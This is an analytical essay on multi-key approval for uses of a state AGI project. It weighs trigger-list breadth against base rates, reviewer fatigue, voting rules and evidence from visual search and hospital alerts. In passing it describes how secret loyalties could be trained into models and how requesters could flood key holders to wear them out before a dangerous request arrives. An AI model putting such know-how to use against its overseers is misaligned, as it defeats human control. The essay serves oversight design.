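# How broad should the list be of AGI uses that need several people's approval?

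## What a trigger list does and the two ways it can fail

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system, or a collection of systems, that can do essentially all the economically useful tasks people do, and do them more cheaply. This definition is stricter than many others. It follows *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a working note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the arrival of very advanced AI. Private companies now lead the field, but a state could take over. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines what would make an AGI project run by the US government safer. It notes that a congressional advisory commission urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" in 2024.

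A state-run project would have to decide who may give the system orders. Rulers have so far depended on soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse. In South Korea in 2024, several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis, and Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* says their refusal probably prevented something worse. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, argues that AI able to do the work of soldiers and civil servants would remove this check, because one leader could then run an army or a ministry through systems that obey only that leader.

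Multi-key control would restore part of the check by design. It allows certain uses of the system only if several designated people each approve. A key holder is a person or body whose approval counts towards the requirement. A trigger is a described kind of use that needs multi-key approval, and the trigger list is all the triggers in force. The broader the list, the more of the system's work the key holders see.

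### From request to decision

Suppose a deputy minister asks the system for a copy of itself that will write attack code on request, so that a security team can test the government's own networks. Before any work starts, the project's software compares the request with the trigger list. If no trigger matches, the system does the work and perhaps logs it. But if the list includes "producing a model without guardrails", meaning without the training and filters that make it refuse harmful requests, the work waits while the request and the deputy minister's reasons go to the key holders. If three of the five key holders must approve, work can begin after the third approval, and the request is rejected once three have refused.

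This process can fail in two ways. A false alarm is a harmless use that the list flags for approval. For example, the minister's team might really want to test the networks, and the key holders would spend part of a morning confirming this. A miss is a dangerous use that goes ahead, either because no trigger covered it or because the key holders approved it.

How often each error occurs depends heavily on the base rate, the share of all requests that are dangerous. If a project receives 10,000 requests a day and two are dangerous, the base rate is one in 5,000. Suppose the list sends 500 of those requests to the key holders, including one of the dangerous two. They then face 499 false alarms and one real danger. The list has already missed the other dangerous request, and the key holders will miss the one they receive unless enough of them recognise it. More triggers might catch both, but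 would also give the key holders more requests to review. The best breadth depends on how quickly their attention falls as that number grows, which needs a separate calculation.

The choice of which uses need several people's approval would be easy for a machine that does one dangerous thing. The owner of a missile launcher, for example, can require it for every launch. An AGI would answer tax enquiries, repair software, plan troop movements and train its own successors. According to Forethought's report on coups, AI companies could likely afford by 2030 to run millions or billions of copies of a system that used computing power as efficiently as the human brain. If each of a million copies, the bottom of that range, made one request a day that took a minute to read, giving every request one approval would occupy about 2,080 people for a full eight-hour day. Requiring three approvals would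 occupy more than 6,000.

Sending nothing to the key holders costs no time at all, and leaves the leader in sole command.

Outright prohibition may be right for some uses, but it fails where the dangerous use and the legitimate one look alike. A team that patches a weakness in a network has to find it first, which is also what an attacker does. Researchers who want to detect secret loyalties (hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve one person's interests) may need to train models that have them. Forethought's report acknowledges that restrictions on such work are hard to specify without making the models much less useful. Triggers are meant for these cases, where one person has a good reason for a use and another could use it to seize power.

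### What published proposals would put behind several people

The coup report has the fullest set of candidates. It proposes that no single person should control enough autonomous weapons to stage a coup, and it sketches two ways to arrange this. Small groups of weapons could each answer to a different officer, so that a general would still have to work through human subordinates. Or a large group could act as one force if several people had to approve its orders before they took effect, and a court might also be able to veto unlawful orders. Only the shared approval of orders is multi-key control in the sense used here, so a state could adopt the first design with no trigger for weapons at all.

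Access to models without guardrails is another candidate. The report suggests confining these models to interfaces that log and monitor their use, requiring several parties' permission, or not training them at all. It also acknowledges that any fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) could produce a model that departs from its original rules, and that technical staff constantly fine-tune models for research. A trigger wide enough to cover every route to a model without guardrails would therefore include much of an AI laboratory's ordinary work.

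The same choice comes up with dual-use AI research, which has both honest and dishonest uses. Once AI systems do most of this research, an executive could instruct them to build secret loyalties into the next generation. One suggestion in the report is to allow dual-use research by default, log it, and later compare the logs with the official duties of whoever ordered it, which would keep the whole category off the trigger list. Another is to train models to refuse such work until several people sign off, which would put the whole category on the list. The report does not choose between them, but it recommends stricter safeguards for projects that use large amounts of computing power.

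For some dangerous capabilities, the report proposes remedies other than requiring several people's approval. It would have several people, with AI assistance, monitor and review offensive hacking. It would mostly share political strategy and persuasion skills with the public, arguing that they threaten everyone else mainly when only one actor has them. A trigger list drawn from the report would therefore leave out some uses that could help a leader take power, and its safety would depend on whether those skills were actually shared.

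The paper offers all of these rules as options and expresses "significant uncertainty" about which would work best. It also gives a reason for restraint, which is that overly cautious rules reduce productivity, making them harder to introduce and easier for a power-seeking leader to remove. Any proposal for a longer list has to address this problem.

Hastings-Woodhouse is more definite about procedure and covers different ground. She proposes a civilian board of technical experts, with binding authority under an act of Congress. The board would vote at four kinds of checkpoint in the life of a model, and each would need a supermajority:

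- before the main training run begins;
- after that run, and before the further training that refines the model;
- before the project uses the model internally;
- before the model gains access to additional systems, data or computing resources.

At each checkpoint, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that going ahead is safe. Stopping would be much easier than starting. The president alone could order an immediate halt to training, and ideally a junior engineer could too, although a longer pause would need more senior consent.

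The training checkpoints on this list would require few votes, because a project trains few frontier models. The number of votes on new permissions depends on what counts as a new permission. If only major steps count, such as connecting a model to the internet, the board might vote a few times a year. If it has to vote every time one of a million copies needs another database, it could never finish. The paper gives examples of both large and small grants of access but no rule for telling them apart.

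The board's remit also excludes most seizures of power. Hastings-Woodhouse would confine the board as far as possible to technical safety and keep it out of decisions about the strategic use of AI, partly to avoid concentrating power in the board itself. She acknowledges that the line between the two is blurred, and she treats concentration of power as beyond her scope. For example, once the board had approved a model for internal use, a president might be able to tell the model to plan the arrest of opposition leaders without another vote, as long as the order required no new permissions.

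Forethought's note on an international project has the shortest list. Its "major decisions" include the fundamental aims that developers train into the system, releases of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and deployment. These need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founding countries. The United States, with 52 per cent of the votes, could pass ordinary decisions alone, but not these. The list's breadth again depends on one word, "deployment", which could mean a single vote when a model enters service or a vote on each important job it takes on afterwards.

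None of these lists comes with an estimate of how many requests it would generate. The paper by Hastings-Woodhouse comes closest, with an illustration: if automated research made development 30 times faster, human review might need 30 times as many hours, or more. A list that kept one board busy for a day a week would then occupy six boards full time. She proposes a hard limit on how much AI may speed up the research. Few governments that believed they were in a race would gladly accept that limit, and without it even a modest list could generate more requests than its key holders could review.

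### What governments have adopted

As of early December 2026, no government is publicly known to have put the uses of advanced AI under multi-key control. The most recent American measures concern the checks that companies run on their own models. On September 29, 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, "super intelligence" being the administration's new name for AI. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists four layers of control: monitoring of models during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the monitoring, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee that reviews the audits. The accord has no formal enforcement mechanism. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed at a meeting on December 3 to have the internal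 team and the auditor in place by the end of the year, and to aim for a first meeting of the board committees by January 31, 2027. A committee that reads audit reports may well improve a company's conduct, but it does not decide in advance whether a particular use may go ahead, and it has no say over what a president orders.

The Super Intelligence Force, which President Trump announced on October 4, could in principle take up the matter. It is led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and has 120 days to report on subjects that include civil liberties and standards for advanced models, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*. If the 120 days run from the announcement, the report is due at the start of February 2027. So far, the force's leaders have spoken publicly about AI companies. Scott Kupor, a vice chair, discussed outside audits and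 independent verification of safety claims in an October interview reported by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Clayton has talked about mandatory incident reports, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*.

Published proposals call for several approvers most clearly for military uses of AGI, where existing rules are limited. Forethought's post on policy ideas notes that in the United States only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons, that the government could rescind it at any time, and that no specific rules cover general-purpose AI in the armed forces. The post lists multi-party authorisation among its ideas for people to develop. It also calls for a template for a government AI project that distributes power carefully, because a government would probably set up its project in a crisis and use whatever plan was available.

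### Why any fixed list errs in both directions

Legal theorists studied this problem long before anyone applied it to AI. Isaac Ehrlich and Richard Posner, in *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974), compared general standards, such as a duty to drive with reasonable care, with precise rules, such as a speed limit. Precise rules are easier to apply, but they forbid some harmless conduct and permit some harmful conduct because lawmakers cannot foresee every circumstance. Frederick Schauer, in *Playing by the Rules* (1991), argued that both errors occur because rules generalise. For example, a restaurant that bans dogs to spare its customers annoyance shuts out dogs that would have bothered nobody and does nothing about noisy people.

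A trigger generalises in the same way. It uses a visible feature of a request as a stand-in for what the project cares about, which is whether the use would help somebody seize power. An over-inclusive list sends many harmless uses to the key holders. For example, a trigger might cover any fine-tuning that makes a model refuse less often. A health ministry needs that kind of fine-tuning if its model will not discuss lethal doses with poison-control doctors, and many other offices need it for equally routine reasons.

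A list that is too narrow lets some dangerous uses go ahead without the key holders' approval. Suppose the list covers orders to more than 100 autonomous weapons but not changes to factories. A leader could then tell the system to convert a delivery drone plant to make weapons without any key holder hearing of it. Forethought's report on coups warns about this case and argues that oversight should depend on what machinery could produce, whatever its intended function. The weapons trigger is also too broad in some cases, since 300 drones would be unable to return to a depot for repairs until several senior people had agreed.

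A new trigger for factories would close the gap, but it would also require approval for every routine change to a drone production line. Some proposals ask for more approvers as the stakes rise, but somebody still has to decide where approval begins. The comparison with law also understates the harm a long list can do. A speed limit that is too strict mainly delays drivers by a few minutes each, whereas a trigger that is too broad both delays the official who needs approval and takes up the key holders' limited attention, which they have to divide among all the triggers. False alarms under one trigger can therefore lead to misses under another.

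## How list length, rare dangers and limited attention interact

Two short formulas show when the attention that a longer list uses up outweighs the extra dangers it covers.

Let N be the number of requests the system receives in a month and p the base rate. A list covers a share s of the dangerous uses and a share f of the harmless ones. The load L is the number of requests that reach the key holders:

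L = N[ps + (1 − p)f]

The detection rate, d(L), is the share of the dangerous requests reaching the key holders that they refuse. It depends on the load because of approval fatigue, the loss of attention to each request as the number of requests grows. In an average month the key holders stop this many dangerous uses:

N × p × s × d(L)

When dangers are rare, harmless requests make up almost the whole load, so a small change in f matters a great deal. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the arithmetic for software that monitors AI agents. If the software wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless actions, people receive 10,000 false alarms for every million such actions.

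### Three lists compared

The following example uses invented numbers. A project receives 10,000 requests a month, five of which are dangerous. One key holder reviews every request the list covers. She refuses 80 per cent of the dangerous ones if she has up to 250 requests to review a month, but only 15 per cent if she has about 4,000.

| List | Dangerous requests sent | Harmless requests sent | Detection rate | Dangerous uses stopped |
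|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 | 20 | 80% | 2.4 |
| Middle | 4 | 200 | 80% | 3.2 |
| Broad | 5 | 4,000 | 15% | 0.75 |

The broad list covers every dangerous use but stops the fewest of the three lists. In an average month, 4.25 dangerous uses go ahead under it, compared with 1.8 under the middle list and 2.6 under the narrow one. The key holder approves all 4.25. If the month has 20 working days, she gets about ten requests a day under the middle list and 200 under the broad one, or one every 2.4 minutes of an eight-hour day.

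The broad list would stop more dangerous requests than the middle one only if it caught more than 3.2 of the five on average, which requires a detection rate above 64 per cent at full load. The same test works for any two lists that face the same requests. The list that stops more is the one with the larger product when its coverage of dangerous uses is multiplied by the detection rate at its load. Going from four dangerous requests to five raises coverage by a quarter, but a one-fifth fall in the detection rate, from 80 to 64 per cent, cancels the gain.

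The fifth dangerous use could well be worth covering with a more precise trigger. The broad list does badly because it adds 3,800 harmless requests to catch that one extra danger. Suppose detection falls in a straight line as the load rises from 250 requests to 4,000. It would then reach 64 per cent at about 1,170 requests, so a list that caught all five dangerous uses with fewer requests than that would stop more of them than the middle list. A list that did so with 250 requests would stop four a month.

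Precision becomes harder to achieve as the number of requests grows. To keep the load under 250, the middle list can flag at most about one harmless request in 40. If the project grew to a million requests a month and the number of dangerous ones stayed at five, the limit would be about one in 4,000. A list that suited the project in its first year could therefore overwhelm the same key holder later, even if no one added a trigger. People can also submit extra requests to wear the key holders out before a dangerous one arrives.

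### Adding key holders

The example has so far had only one key holder, and multi-key control needs several. Suppose a second person also reviews every request on the list, and a refusal by either one blocks it. A dangerous use now goes ahead only if both approve it. If the second key holder is just as likely to catch a danger whatever the first one decided, the chance that both miss it is (1 − d)², and their joint detection rate is

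1 − (1 − d)²

On the middle list, adding a second key holder who checks independently raises detection from 80 to 96 per cent, and the pair stop 3.84 dangerous uses a month. On the broad list, detection rises from 15 to about 28 per cent, and they stop 1.39 a month. If the second key holder copies the first, the pair stop no more than one key holder would alone, which is 3.2 a month on the middle list and 0.75 on the broad list.

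So even two fully independent key holders on the broad list do less than half as well as one on the middle list. The broad list would need seven such key holders to do better than that one, each reading all 4,005 requests.

Dividing the requests among key holders works better than having everyone read all of them. If 17 key holders each took fewer than 250 requests a month, detection would stay at 80 per cent, and the broad list would stop four dangerous uses with one approval per request. Requiring two independent approvals per request would take 33 key holders and stop 4.8. By this arithmetic, a state willing to find 33 key holders could run a long list safely. But each of them would have to be senior enough to refuse a head of government, and a leader who could choose which key holders saw a request would need to win over only two.

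Full independence is also hard to achieve. Even when a second checker doesn't know the first one's result, the chance that both miss a danger is not simply the product of their separate chances, because some dangers are harder for everyone to spot. Engineers met this problem when they installed two separately written programs to guard against the failure of either one. *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 system* explains it with Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 model. If one program fails on an input, the input was probably difficult, so the other program is more likely than usual to fail on it too.

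The same could happen with two key holders who never speak to each other. Suppose half the dangerous requests are obvious and both people always catch them, while the other half are well disguised and each person catches 60 per cent of them. Each person still catches 80 per cent overall. Together they catch 84 per cent of the disguised requests and 92 per cent of all dangerous requests, but multiplying their overall miss rates would have suggested 96 per cent. The middle list then stops 3.68 dangerous uses instead of 3.84.

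Analysts of human error in places such as nuclear plants grade how much one action depends on another. Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes a standard method with five levels of dependence, from zero to complete. Each level has its own equation for the chance that a second action fails after a first has failed. A project could use a similar scale to decide how much to discount the protection from each additional approver, but it would need evidence on how dependent real second checkers are.

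The voting rule also matters. Under the three-of-five rule in the deputy minister's case, at least three key holders must refuse a request to block it. If the key holders judge independently and each detects 80 per cent of dangers, the rule blocks 94 per cent. If each detects 15 per cent, as on an overloaded list, it blocks fewer than 3 per cent, and the broad list would stop about one dangerous use every seven or eight months. Five keys are then worse than one, because a majority vote outperforms a single key holder only when each key holder detects more than half of the dangers.

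### What a second approval costs

A rule that lets either key holder block a request also blocks more harmless ones. Suppose each key holder wrongly refuses 2 per cent of the harmless requests. On the middle list, one key holder wrongly refuses four a month and two independent key holders about eight. On the broad list the number rises from 80 to about 158. (A key holder who has begun rubber-stamping, or approving without a check that could have led to refusal, would refuse fewer harmless requests too, so these last figures may be too high.)

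Economists have studied this trade-off in organisations that choose between projects. Sah and Stiglitz (1986), in *The Architecture of Economic Systems*, asked how an organisation's structure combines the errors of people who sometimes reject good projects and accept bad ones. An earlier discussion paper (Sah and Stiglitz, 1985) sets out the model in detail. In a "hierarchy", a project goes ahead only if two bureaus in turn accept it. In a "polyarchy", either of two firms can take it up alone. If each evaluator accepts a given project with probability q, the hierarchy accepts it with probability q² and the polyarchy with probability q(2 − q).

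In a polyarchy, where either of two reviewers can approve a project, the chance of approval is 2q(1 − q) higher than when both must approve, where q is the chance that each reviewer approves it. This holds for good and bad projects, so requiring both approvals lets through fewer of each, however one defines good and bad.

The two structures give different results only when one evaluator favours a project and the other opposes it, so the choice between them depends only on those projects. Sah and Stiglitz conclude that an organisation should require both approvals when such projects would lose money on average.

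The same reasoning can show whether a second key is worthwhile. On the middle list, it stops 0.64 more dangerous uses a month but also blocks 3.9 more harmless ones, so it is worthwhile if letting one dangerous use through is worse than blocking about six harmless ones. On the broad list, it again stops about 0.64 more dangerous uses but blocks 78 more harmless ones, which raises the threshold from about six to 123. An attempt to seize power would surely be worse than blocking 123 harmless uses, so the second key is probably worthwhile on both lists. However, the same extra protection blocks 20 times as many harmless uses on the broad list as on the middle one.

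These sums hold only if a key holder works as carefully in a pair as alone, and Sah and Stiglitz give a reason to doubt that. When they let evaluators choose how strict to be, those in the hierarchy set a lower bar than those in the polyarchy, because each knew that someone else was also checking. This is sensible in the model, since two strict evaluators in a row would reject too many good projects, but it can undo the benefit of a second key. Two independent key holders match a single one who detects 80 per cent of dangers only if each of them still detects about 55 per cent. If sharing the job pushed their detection rates below that, a single key holder would be safer.

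The discussion paper also points out that requiring both evaluators to accept a project gives the same outcomes as letting either veto it, ignoring the time and effort of coordination. This assumes that evaluators look at everything. If key holders are overloaded, an unread request waits under an approval rule but goes ahead under a veto rule. A project with a long list would therefore be safer with approvals, though its queue of requests would grow.

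The right number of required approvals also depends on the organisation's circumstances. In a later article, *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, Sah and Stiglitz (1988) derived the best committee size and level of consensus by weighing the gains from more evaluation against its cost. For a trigger list, the relevant circumstances include how many requests each member has to read.

### Simulations of tiring reviewers

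The detection rates in the invented example were chosen to make a point. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Turan (2026) tested a similar idea in a simulation based on actions that AI coding agents might take, such as deleting files or releasing software. Turan, an independent researcher, labelled 125 actions by hand, deliberately favouring hard cases: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked. The last two groups, 83 actions in total, counted as dangerous. A software guard gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100 and sent those at or above a threshold to a simulated human reviewer.

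The reviewer tired according to an assumed formula. After ℓ requests, the chance of catching a danger was

r(ℓ) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

where C is the reviewer's capacity. A reviewer with a capacity of 25 catches every danger among the first 25 requests, has a 60 per cent chance by the 45th, and stays at 20 per cent from the 65th onwards. Turan varied the threshold, and with it the share of actions sent for review, and counted the dangerous actions that went ahead for either reason: because the guard did not send them, or because the tired reviewer approved them.

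| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send | Danger let through at that share | Danger let through if all are sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

For all three reviewers, sending everything let through 13 to 17 percentage points more danger than sending about two-thirds. The safest share to send was higher for the reviewer with the most capacity.

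These results illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence of how large the effect is. Turan acknowledges that the pattern follows directly from the assumed formula, which nobody has fitted to data from real people. The formula also assumes that a fresh reviewer never errs, so real reviewers would probably let more of the dangerous actions through. All the results come from one small set of actions.

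The 64 per cent figure in particular is a poor guide to an AGI project. Two-thirds of Turan's actions were dangerous, so most of what the reviewer saw deserved attention. If only one request in 2,000 is dangerous, a list that sends 64 per cent of requests for review would make the dangerous ones hard to spot among the harmless ones. The middle list in the invented example sends 2 per cent.

Even the base rate was open to dispute, because the labels were one person's judgments. To test them, Turan had three AI personas, instructed to be cautious, pragmatic or strict about compliance, label the same actions. Their agreement was moderate, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement. The cautious persona labeled 45 of the 125 actions safe, and the pragmatic one labeled 87 safe. AI personas are a rough substitute for human reviewers, but officials could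 easily differ as much over which uses of an AGI threaten to concentrate power, and each would then calculate a different p.

Turan took the idea of a tiring reviewer from research on "learning to defer", in which an AI system learns which cases to decide itself and which to pass to a person. Most of that research assumed that the person was equally reliable all day. In *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation*, Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues (2026) instead simulated experts who improved during a short warm-up and then declined as cases accumulated. On one set of images, the experts started at 70 to 90 per cent accuracy, peaked at 80 to 100 and declined towards a floor of 40 to 50. When deciding whether to pass on another case, the system took into account how many it had already passed on.

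A person and an AI sharing the work classified images more accurately than either did alone. This supports limiting what people review, but it does not show that the rest can safely go unreviewed, because in these experiments the AI classified every image the person did not see. A request that no trigger covers may get no check at all, so a project that shortens its list to spare its key holders has to accept that risk or find another safeguard for the uses it removes.

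A fixed curve may also be wrong for a particular person. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026) had their system estimate the expert's current reliability from recent results. The experts were again simulated, though some followed the accuracy curves of real people who had labelled images. The method outperformed standard ones that ignored changes over time. It would be difficult to use for key holders because it requires fairly quick feedback on whether past decisions were right. A project with five dangerous requests a month would have few informative cases, and a long run of correct approvals for harmless requests is little evidence that the key holder would notice a dangerous one.

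### Whether costly misses justify a broad list

A seizure of power could be permanent, while a false alarm wastes perhaps an hour. So it seems that a list should be broad and include any trigger its writers are unsure about.

The argument is sound if the detection rate does not fall as requests increase. Suppose the key holder in the invented example still caught 80 per cent of dangers at 4,000 requests a month. The broad list would stop four dangerous uses instead of 3.2, but would require 3,801 more reviews. The extra reviews are worthwhile if one miss does more harm than about 4,750 reviews, and a successful coup would do far more. Turan got a similar result before adding fatigue to the model. When the worst misses were weighted at 50 times a false alarm, the policy with the lowest total penalty was to send almost everything to the human.

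At a detection rate of 15 per cent, the broad list produces more misses and more false alarms than the middle list, so it is worse however heavily misses are weighted. The worse a miss is, the stronger the case for the middle list. In Turan's results with fatigue, sending everything to the reviewer also comes out worse, even though the results count only the danger let through and give no weight to the reviewer's time.

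At intermediate detection rates, the choice does depend on the burden of extra reviews. If reviewers at full load still caught 70 per cent of dangerous uses, the broad list would stop 3.5 of them, 0.3 more than the middle list, and each extra one would take about 12,700 additional reviews. A government might reasonably accept that. Below 64 per cent, the extra reviews would stop no additional dangerous uses. People who agree about how terrible a coup would be can therefore still disagree about the list if they expect different detection rates at high load.

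Weather forecasters face a version of this problem. In the standard calculation, a forecaster should issue a warning whenever the expected loss from an unannounced storm exceeds the cost of precautions, so a very destructive storm justifies a warning even when it is unlikely. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited* (Roulston and Smith, 2004) modifies this calculation by making the share of people who heed a warning depend on how often earlier warnings proved false. The forecaster then has to choose a warning threshold that also accounts for its effect on how many people will act.

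Sorkin and Woods (1985), in *Systems with Human Monitors*, reached a related conclusion about cockpits and control rooms, where an automatic alarm alerts a human operator. Designers usually chose the setting that best balanced detections and false alarms for the alarm alone. In Sorkin and Woods's analysis, a different setting worked better for the alarm and operator together, and designers could make large gains by considering the operator's workload. Designers of a trigger list would make a similar mistake if they judged each trigger by the dangerous uses it covers, without counting the requests that other triggers already send to the same people.

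## What happens to attention when approvals pile up

The comparison of lists in the invented example depended on approval fatigue, a name that covers at least four separate processes.

Repeated approvals can weaken attention through habituation, in which people respond less to a prompt because it keeps recurring, whether or not it was ever wrong. A key holder who has opened the same form 40 times may stop reading the one paragraph that changes. People can also respond less because they have learned that alarms are usually false, which is sensible but can lead them to miss a real one. Time pressure affects even those who trust the alarms, since someone with two minutes for a request that needs twenty has to guess. Finally, people tend to overlook things that rarely appear, even when they are looking for them and have plenty of time.

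The remedies differ too. A redesigned form might counter habituation, but it would do little for a key holder who has correctly learned that the last 800 requests were harmless. More key holders would relieve time pressure, but dangerous requests would be just as rare for each of them.

### Why people miss rare things

In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the pictures contained one. When only one picture in 100 did, they missed 30 per cent, according to the summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. They also became much quicker to decide that a picture contained no tool.

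Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and experts show it too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* lists later studies that found it in radiologists, airport screeners and drivers watching for hazards. The radiologist study, *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a working hospital's ordinary screening over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 together. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers during ordinary screening than in the later session, where half the cases were cancers.

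Detection can fall further when a target is extremely rare. Mitroff and Biggs's *The ultra-rare-item effect* studied millions of searches by players of a game who looked for 78 kinds of illegal item. Players spotted 92 per cent of the items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*.

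In the invented example, about 2 per cent of the requests on the middle list are dangerous, compared with 0.125 per cent, or one in 801, on the broad list. The game is only a loose guide to these rates, because its rare items appeared among more common ones that players were also looking for. But it weakens the earlier case for dividing the broad list among 17 key holders. Each would have time to read every request they received, but would see a dangerous one only about once every three and a half months, so detection might fall below 80 per cent.

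Some of these misses are easy to prevent. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that people answer faster when targets are rare, and that they caught their mistakes when they could correct their last answer. They had often noticed the target but had already responded out of habit. A delay between the final approval and the start of work, during which any key holder could withdraw consent, might catch such errors.

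*Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an attempt to reduce people's tendency to miss rare targets. Researchers tried several changes, including slowing people down and having two people search together. The only change that raised detection of rare targets was adding bursts in which targets were common and people learned whether they had been right, and this also increased false alarms. Joint searching did not help, which matters for multi-key control because a second key holder would be just as unused to seeing a dangerous request as the first.

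People may miss rare targets because their attention drifts. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked 60 people searching for targets that appeared in either 10 or 50 per cent of trials, and attributed most misses of the rare targets to mind wandering. This suggests that people who care about the task should do better, and two studies offer some support. The study of intrinsic motivation found that being motivated reduced the effect of rarity. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that rewards also reduced it, although rarity influenced performance more strongly than reward did.

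A key holder reads documents rather than searching images, so the exact percentages will not transfer. Medical screening is still a closer comparison than older vigilance research, in which people watched for brief signals. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out, a screening image stays in view until the expert moves on, and so does a written request.

### Hospital prescribing alerts

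Doctors who prescribe by computer get a warning when a drug might interact with another or cause an allergic reaction. They can cancel the prescription or override the warning. An override resembles a key holder's approval in that it lets the flagged action go ahead.

Published override rates for alerts vary widely, and some become less accurate as reviews copy them from one another. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) quotes the common range of 49 to 96 per cent, which comes from a 2006 review by van der Sijs and colleagues. For allergy alerts alone, a more recent review found 44 to 97 per cent, according to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026).

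*Factors Influencing Health Care Professionals' Perceptions of Frequent Drug–Drug Interaction Alerts* (Biady, Lee and colleagues, 2024) gives a rate of "up to 90%" for alerts about drug interactions. In *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns* (Alruwaili, Ugwu and Ugwu, 2026), this has become a rate that consistently exceeds 90 per cent. That review also credits "Ancker et al." with showing that heavy alerting shifts clinicians from analysis to mental shortcuts. Ancker's 2017 paper contains no such finding, since it analysed computer records and did not observe how anyone reasoned.

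Ancker and colleagues tested two explanations of alert fatigue against each other. If clinicians were overloaded, they should accept fewer alerts when they had more work, more complex work or more uninformative alerts. If they were habituating, their response to a new alert should peak early and then decline. The records covered 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between January 2010 and June 2013, and included about 1.27 million reminders (for example, that a vaccination was due) and 326,000 drug alerts.

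For each additional reminder per visit, the likelihood that a clinician would accept any of them was 30 per cent lower. Acceptance also fell by 10 per cent when the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient in the same year rose by five percentage points. The number of patients or visits a clinician had in a year made no difference. Acceptance of the six new reminders in the study did not generally decline. It dropped after an early peak for only one, a flu vaccination reminder, which many patients no longer needed later in the season.

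These results suggest that the number of prompts arriving together and the share that are repeats matter more than how busy someone is overall. They are not conclusive, because the clinicians who received more reminders may have differed in other ways, and six new reminders are a weak test of habituation. Also, clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit accepted more reminders, which is the opposite of what the overload explanation would predict. The researchers suspect that some unmeasured feature of the patients explains this.

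Earlier studies, which Ancker and colleagues summarise, had mixed results. Embi and Leonard (2012) found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 per cent over 36 weeks, which is consistent with habituation. In a randomised trial by Baseman and colleagues (2013), the odds that a recipient remembered a message's content fell by 41 per cent with each extra public health message a week, so even small volumes can have an effect. But the 2006 review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and the share overridden, and neither did Bryant and colleagues (2014).

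A low volume does not guarantee attention either. The median clinician in Ancker's study received 966 drug alerts a year, or about 80 a month, plus some 350 reminders. That is well below the 250 requests a month that the key holder in the invented example could handle with no loss of attention, yet the clinicians accepted fewer than 1 per cent of the drug alerts.

### Why a high override rate does not prove inattention

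If 99 out of 100 warnings are wrong, a doctor who reads every one with care will still override 99.

Masud and colleagues examined the 101,492 drug allergy alerts that prescribers at an Alabama hospital received in 2023. The prescribers overrode 98.9 per cent of them, perhaps often for good reason rather than from inattention. In 70 per cent of cases the patient had received the same drug before, and in 52 per cent of all cases the patient had received it after staff recorded the allergy. Only about one alert in ten was for the drug listed as the cause of an allergy, and the rest were for related drugs. The researchers think the hospital could suppress between 52 and 70 per cent of the alerts without harm.

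Their figures also show signs of inattention. If doctors were sorting good alerts from bad, they should have overridden far fewer when the patient had no record of taking the drug. They overrode 98.8 per cent of those alerts, compared with 98.9 per cent for patients who had taken it. Even when the recorded reaction was potentially life-threatening, they overrode 98.5 per cent. Physicians at the hospital told the researchers that they often know a false alert is coming and pick a meaningless reason for overriding it, such as the default option. So most of the alerts were probably wrong, and many doctors had probably stopped reading them.

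A falling override rate can also be misleading. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital where pharmacists' override rate fell from 93 to 86 per cent after the hospital retired irrelevant alerts. The pharmacists may have paid more attention to the remaining alerts, but the rate could have fallen just as much with no change in attention. Suppose pharmacists override 93 of 100 alerts, and the hospital removes 50 that they always overrode. They will then override 43 of the remaining 50, or 86 per cent.

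To measure attention, somebody has to judge whether each override was right. In a study by Miller and colleagues (2011), which Ancker's paper also describes, experts reviewed patients' records to identify inappropriate overrides of interaction alerts. The only factor associated with these overrides was the number of non-critical alerts that arrived at the same time. This is the most direct clinical support for the idea that false alarms under one trigger can cause misses under another. Masud and colleagues cite research linking inappropriate overrides to a sixfold increase in the risk of harm from a drug.

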